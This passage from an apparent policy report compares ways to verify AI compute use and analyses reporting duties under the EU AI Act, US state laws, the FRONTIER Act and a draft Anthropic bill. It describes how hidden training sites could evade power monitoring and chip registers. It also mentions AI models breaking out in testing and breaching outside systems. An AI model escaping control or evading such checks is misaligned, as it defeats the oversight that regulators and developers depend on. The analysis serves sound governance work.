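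| Set of checks | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Needs research; weak chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Outside sensors | Inspectors measure power and re-run samples | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
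| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable soon; depends on who knows and who talks |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Usable soon; well-prepared staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments gather their own evidence | Already in use elsewhere; hard for others to verify |

The paper concludes that a determined government could probably get round the three technical sets until research improves them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated that basic compute accounting and registers of chip use could be ready within a year, re-running samples in one to five years, and tamper-proof devices attached to chips in two to five. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals for controlling AI internationally. Seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work.

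Staff are a useful source because a large project is hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. The RAND paper proposes letting inspectors show employees the parts of a declaration about their own work and ask in private whether those parts are true. Staff may become a weaker source as AI does more of the research, since fewer people would know what a company was training.

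### Companies, chips and jobs with no second record

Compute accounting is harder for a company such as Google, which has no trading partner whose records an inspector could compare with its own. The inspector would have to seek evidence from the chip factories, the electricity company and Google's own staff. Re-running samples of the declared training would still work, because it tests the training directly and doesn't depend on another company's records.

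Compute accounting also fails for accelerators that nobody has declared. Under a draft treaty from MIRI, groups of fewer than 16 H100s would not have to be registered. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) investigates whether electricity data could reveal scattered sites of about that size. Each would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. At 40% utilisation, about 50 such sites could do 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, not counting any extra compute needed to train across distant sites.

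A site with its own meter would be fairly easy to spot because its power use hardly changes. Of 796 measured buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had power use that steady. British Columbia's electricity company found similar loads at illegal cannabis farms by comparing readings at different points on its network, and cut electricity theft by over 80%.

An operator could hide a site better by drawing power through a larger business's meter. Parshall assumes that the larger business would need to use at least five times as much power as the hidden site. Finding such sites would take physical visits. In many scenarios, the number needed would be about the same as US workplace-safety inspectors make, roughly 30,000 a year. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power.

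A chip register would make scattered training harder, because scattered training needs more hardware in total than training in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cautions that evaders could make up the difference with older chips that were never registered.

Some quantities, such as private fine-tuning on a company's own hardware, have no second record. The software company's ten-minute job takes a sixth of an accelerator-hour, so the 3.36 million unexplained hours could contain 20 million such jobs. Compute accounting can't supply the missing record, however accurate it becomes. A buyer who asks for safety scores would have to trust the seller or run the tests itself.

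### A public observatory for chip telemetry

Most of the experiments on these methods used single chips, small machines or simulations. One proposal would gather better evidence through a public observatory, in which publicly funded computing centres publish telemetry from their AI jobs and label what each job was. Switzerland could go first with its Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 NVIDIA accelerators. Researchers there developed Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data, so they have less to keep secret than a company would.

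The observatory would first test whether telemetry can distinguish training, inference and non-AI work on large machines. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did this well, but on machines with at most eight chips. The centres could later add power sensors, network taps and signed records from the chips, so researchers could compare the methods on the same jobs and agree on common standards.

The companies that regulators worry about are unlikely to volunteer, and a company that does might present its participation as a substitute for inspection. Telemetry alone could also be forged. These are reasons not to use the observatory to enforce rules, but it could still show how well the methods work when everyone is honest.

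A full set of compute accounts would be a useful addition to the published data. If an open centre with nothing to hide could account for only 90% of its accelerator-hours, a regulator would know that a 10% gap at a private company is weak evidence of cheating. If the centre could account for 99%, the same gap at the company would justify an investigation.

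## How laws and proposals assign reporting duties

Compute accounting and the other checks all start from a record that a company must hand over. The table below shows which layer of the supply chain has the best record of each quantity, who could confirm it, and which layers could provide only a guess.

| Quantity | Best observer | Useful second witness | Cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | Chip maker and resellers: serial numbers and buyers | Cloud operator: the chips in its buildings | Developer, fine-tuner and deployer, beyond any chips they own |
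| Computing a customer uses | Cloud operator: allocation logs and bills | The customer: its own job logs | Chip maker: its records stop at the sale |
| Compute behind one model | Developer: knows which jobs fed the model | Cloud operator: billed hours set a ceiling | Chip maker, fine-tuner and deployer: no training logs |
| Electricity | Cloud operator: server readings and often the building meter | The utility, outside the five layers: its own meter | Chip maker, and anyone using a hosted model |
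| Effect of fine-tuning | Fine-tuner: can test the model before and after | Developer, if it runs the fine-tuning service | Chip maker; cloud operator, which has hours but not the model |
| Use of a model | Its host, a developer or cloud operator: tokens and accounts | Deployer: knows its own business | Chip maker; developer of an open-weight model |
| Incidents in testing | Developer: transcripts and instructions | Supplier of the test environment: traffic logs | Everyone else: nothing links the event to a test |
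| Harm in use | Deployer: receives the complaint | Fine-tuner or developer: logs that explain the cause | Chip maker and cloud operator |

Most laws on the most capable models put nearly every duty on the developer, even though the developer is the best observer in only two rows of the table, or three when it hosts its own model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to following the table because it divides duties among the developer of the model, the provider of the finished AI system (often a fine-tuner) and the deployer. For example, an employer might use hiring software that a software company built on a developer's language model. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the strictest rules will apply to this software from December 2027.

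Some information has to pass down the supply chain. The developer must give the software company documentation that covers what the model can and can't do, its architecture, its number of weights, and the type and origin of its training data. The software company must then tell the employer, in written instructions, how accurate the system is and what human oversight it needs.

Other information passes up the supply chain. Besides reporting serious incidents, the employer has to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The software company has to collect data on how its product performs in use. The developer keeps a file on the model for the Commission's AI Office, including the model's training compute and energy use.

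The six-month rule requires the employer and the software company to keep only the logs they control. If the developer hosts the model, it has the transcripts and may delete them after 30 days. Six months seems sensible because the median gap between the start of a harm and its recorded date is 117 days, but the developer's transcripts could be gone by then.

The Act lists compute and energy among the information developers must prepare for the AI Office, but not among the information they must give companies that build on their models. Yet a fine-tuner needs the original model's compute to apply the one-third rule. A small company without that figure has to use the Commission's fixed threshold, even though the AI Office could request it from the developer.

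The developer of a free and open-source model without systemic risk doesn't have to give documentation to companies that build on it. But a company that uses the model in a high-risk system it provides still needs a written agreement with the developer. A developer that lets anyone download its model doesn't know who these companies are, and it would have little reason to sign thousands of agreements.

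For incidents in a developer's own tests, the Act assigns the reporting duty to the right part of the supply chain but defines a reportable incident too vaguely. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on that definition. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of Australia's health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It wants the authorities to interpret the duty in light of its purpose and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

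The Act puts no reporting duty on chip makers, or on cloud operators that only rent out machines.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws follow nearly the same template. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), each applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These "frontier developers" must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year are "large" frontier developers, which must also make further disclosures and publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

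Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country.

These duties depend on a compute figure that nobody has to file. The transparency report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but not its compute. If a developer calculates that a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer files nothing about that model, so the state has no figure to question. Cloud operators don't have to tell the state how many hours they billed.

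Kaplan's disclosure means that these laws don't treat most of Anthropic's 2026 models as frontier models. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical safety incidents with models below the threshold. If Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is right, Anthropic would have had no duty to report the Opus 4.7 break-ins to California even if someone had been hurt.

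#### Filings on internal use

Large developers in Illinois must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every quarter, or on another schedule the agency agrees to. California has a similar duty. These filings are useful because a model can do a lot inside a company before the public hears of it, and no one else in the supply chain has the developer's internal records.

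However, they cover only extreme risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, committing a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The false police tip and the visa applications fell far short of this definition.

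The filings also summarise the developer's judgement without the measurements behind it. Two companies could both call the risk low even if only one had searched its test records. The state would learn more if the summary included a few numbers, such as how many transcripts the company searched and how much of its compute its own agents used.

#### Illinois's audits

Of California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois requires outside audits. Each large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties, but let them decide how much to do so.

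Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, so the audit won't produce figures on energy or use, which the developer doesn't have to report. Compute may be an exception, because a developer can't show that it has complied without showing which of its models are above 10²⁶ FLOP. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask for the training records of models just below that threshold. Whether developers would have to provide them depends on how Illinois interprets "reasonably necessary"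 access.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit. Later violations cost up to $3 million.

Employees could fill some of the gaps, as the RAND paper on verifying agreements suggests. Illinois bars retaliation against "covered employees" who report dangers and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But "covered employees" are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the company's accelerators probably isn't covered, though they would be among the first to notice an undeclared training run. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

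### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and it has six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's forerunner was a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covered topics such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

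The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, which compare with the state laws like this:

| Tier | Test beyond 10²⁶ FLOP | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, all frontier developers | None | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| State laws, large | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Risk framework, summaries of risk assessments; yearly audit in Illinois |
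| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | None | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Risk framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on risk from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spent in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

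A test based on spending can cover developers that a revenue test would miss. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI development over three years and earned $100 million would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws. Spending is also easier to check than FLOP, since accountants already examine it.

Every tier still begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the bill would make that number hard to lower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would review it at least every two years, but only to decide whether an increase is warranted. The sponsors presumably expected the compute behind the strongest models to keep growing. If better methods reduce it instead, only Congress could lower the threshold. States probably couldn't fill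 the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas.

The bill's definition of an incident is better than the states' because it includes loss of control of a frontier model even if no one is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach if the models were above the threshold. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

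#### Fine-tuners under the bill

The FRONTIER Act addresses fine-tuning mainly through duties on the developer. Publishing a model's weights or opening a new fine-tuning service can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new transparency report. This makes the developer consider fine-tuning before others can do it, but provides no information about the fine-tuning that follows.

The bill also counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the company may now be a frontier developer. It would need the first developer's compute figure to know, and that developer had no duty to publish it. It is less clear whether a company becomes a frontier developer by briefly fine-tuning a model that was already above the threshold. The bill applies to a company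 that has trained a frontier model "using" that much compute, which suggests that a tiny addition wouldn't count, but regulations would have to settle this.

#### Choosing and checking the verifiers

Under the bill, independent verification organisations would assess the very large developers and could see their unredacted records at any time. To get a licence from Commerce, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.

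A developer choosing a verifier has a motive to pick a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had assessed turned out not to have acceptable safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put their doubts in writing.

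The test of "acceptable" is less impressive. A verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could weigh those very differently.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A developer that filed a month late could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, Commerce could also suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one.

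### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of its own AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

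Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

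The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both require an outside assessor to warn the government, which the state laws don't do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department after deciding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours start when the assessment ends, so an evaluator that found the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could wait more than five weeks to report it.

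One argument for Anthropic's approach is that a court, though slower than an official, is harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes. Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon in court, and Hashim, though critical, accepts that the executive branch has targeted the company. He also considers the draft's provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automating AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Developers are best placed to observe these areas, and most of the alarming evidence from 2026 concerned them.

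An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which also proposes quarterly reports on automated research, goes further than either bill. The government would examine developers itself, with help from private verifiers it accredits. Developers could choose an accredited verifier for some work, but they would also undergo audits assigned by the government. This plan would most directly address the problem of companies choosing their own auditors, but it would also need the most government staff who understand frontier models.

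### Duties on cloud operators and chip makers

Rules and proposals for the other layers of the supply chain come from export control and energy policy. They include the November 2026 rule on remote access, the EU's database of data-centre electricity and the proposed Chip Security Act. They aren't meant to produce figures for AI safety, and none requires an operator to confirm how much compute a developer used.

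Some of the records would still be held by the same government body. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, which also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce would then have developers' filings in one office and information about data centres and chip exports in another. The European Commission can request a model's compute and energy figures and also runs the database of data-centre electricity. Comparing these records would be an easy first check, although a site's total electricity use can't confirm one model's share without the operator's logs.

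The closest thing to a general duty on cloud operators, the customer checks planned under Executive Order 14110, died with the order.

### The case for putting duties on developers

Supporters of the developer-centred laws reasonably argue that these are easier to enforce. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a small agency can know all of them and easily tell which one has failed to report. If 300 travel companies had to file instead, the same agency would spend its time working out who they were.

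Developers also know the most about their models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law as a bet on that expertise. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The report presents this as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might quickly go out of date. Since finishing work on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California agency that receives the incident reports.

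Supporters of rules on models also make an economic argument, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They want developers to bear the cost of compliance so that everyone else can use AI freely. Supporters of rules on uses want those who use AI to bear it, so that developers are free to experiment. The Carnegie Endowment sees serious objections to both approaches and warns that rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models.

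Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that because the FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, verification methods can change as the models do. OpenAI also supports independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Critics note that a developer's transparency report describes an open-weight model only as it was at release, before anyone else altered it. Matias and Zhang propose reporting across the whole deployment chain largely in response to this problem.

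The other main objection is developers' self-interest. Under the state laws, the developer calculates whether it is covered, writes its own safety framework, decides whether an event was an incident, and in Illinois hires the auditor. California still relies more on developers' own judgments than on outside checks, and *Trust but Verify* itself says the state needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents. It also says the state should prepare for AI that fully automates its own research.

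The two sides are partly answering different questions. Developers are few and know their models well, which are good reasons to make them responsible for a model's safety and to have them report compute and test incidents, which they know most about. Those reasons don't justify making developers report what a clinic's patients experience or how much electricity a landlord's building uses, because a developer can be fully liable for a figure and still not have it. The FRONTIER Act at least leaves room to assign those reports to others, since it would let states keep regulating deployers and users.

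### Where duties and knowledge don't match

Setting the rules against the quantities gives this picture of the main reporting duties:

| Quantity | Who has to report it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | US exporters, through licences and export filings | What most buyers still have a year later |
| Computing a customer uses | Data centres that need a licence to serve Chinese companies | Customers from almost everywhere else |
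| Compute behind one model | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Any figure for US states |
| Electricity | Data-centre operators in the EU; developers, for each model | Operators' readings for developers that rent |
| Effect of fine-tuning | In the EU, modifiers that use over a third of the original compute | Nearly all fine-tuning |
| Use of a model | Nobody, under these laws | Tokens, accounts and purposes |
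| Incidents in testing | Developers, if the harm is severe enough | Most breakouts so far |
| Harm in use | In the EU, deployers and providers of high-risk systems, and developers of the most powerful models | Harm from most other systems |

Three of these duties fall on companies that can't see the information they have to report or judge. A developer that rents its chips can't see how much energy they use, a fine-tuner can't see how much compute was used to train the original model, and a chip exporter can't see who a foreign data centre's customers are. In each case, a company at another layer of the supply chain has the information, but the law doesn't require that company to share it.

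Gaps in reporting are harder to close for quantities that nobody has to report, because there is no existing duty to extend. No law requires developers to say how they divide their compute between research and customers, and Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme remains voluntary. Nobody has to report the compute used to run finished models either.

Use has the fewest entries in the table. In state transparency reports, developers list a model's *intended* uses before release. In the imaginary case, that report might mention summarising documents. None of these laws would require anyone to report that 40 clinics now use a version of the model on patients' letters, even though the software company that sells that version has a customer list.
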